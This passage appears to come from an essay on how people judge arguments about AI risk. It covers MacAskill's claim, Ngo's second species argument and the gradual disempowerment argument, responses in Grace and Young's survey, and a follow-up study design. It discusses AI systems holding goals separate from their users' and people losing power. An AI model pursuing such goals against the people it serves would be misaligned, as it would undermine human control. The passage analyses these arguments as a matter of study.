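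People can also give similar ratings for different reasons, which a single number doesn't reveal. Ngo expected people to reject MacAskill's first claim for several reasons. Some would think that AI systems won't have goals separate from those of their users, and others that people will keep enough power whatever goals the systems have. Some would expect alignment to be easy. Others would accept a future they had not chosen, much as our great-great-grandparents might have had to accept our world. Doubting that AI systems will have separate goals, or expecting alignment to be easy, counts against the classic case and Ngo's version of the second species argument, but barely affects the argument for gradual disempowerment.

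Each participant in Grace and Young's survey read only one argument, so the results cannot show whether anyone would accept one and reject another. Researchers could test this by giving the same people both arguments and asking how their estimate for each would change if they learned that a sudden jump in capability was impossible. Someone who lowered only their estimate for the classic case would be treating the two as distinct, though whether they were right would still depend on the premises.
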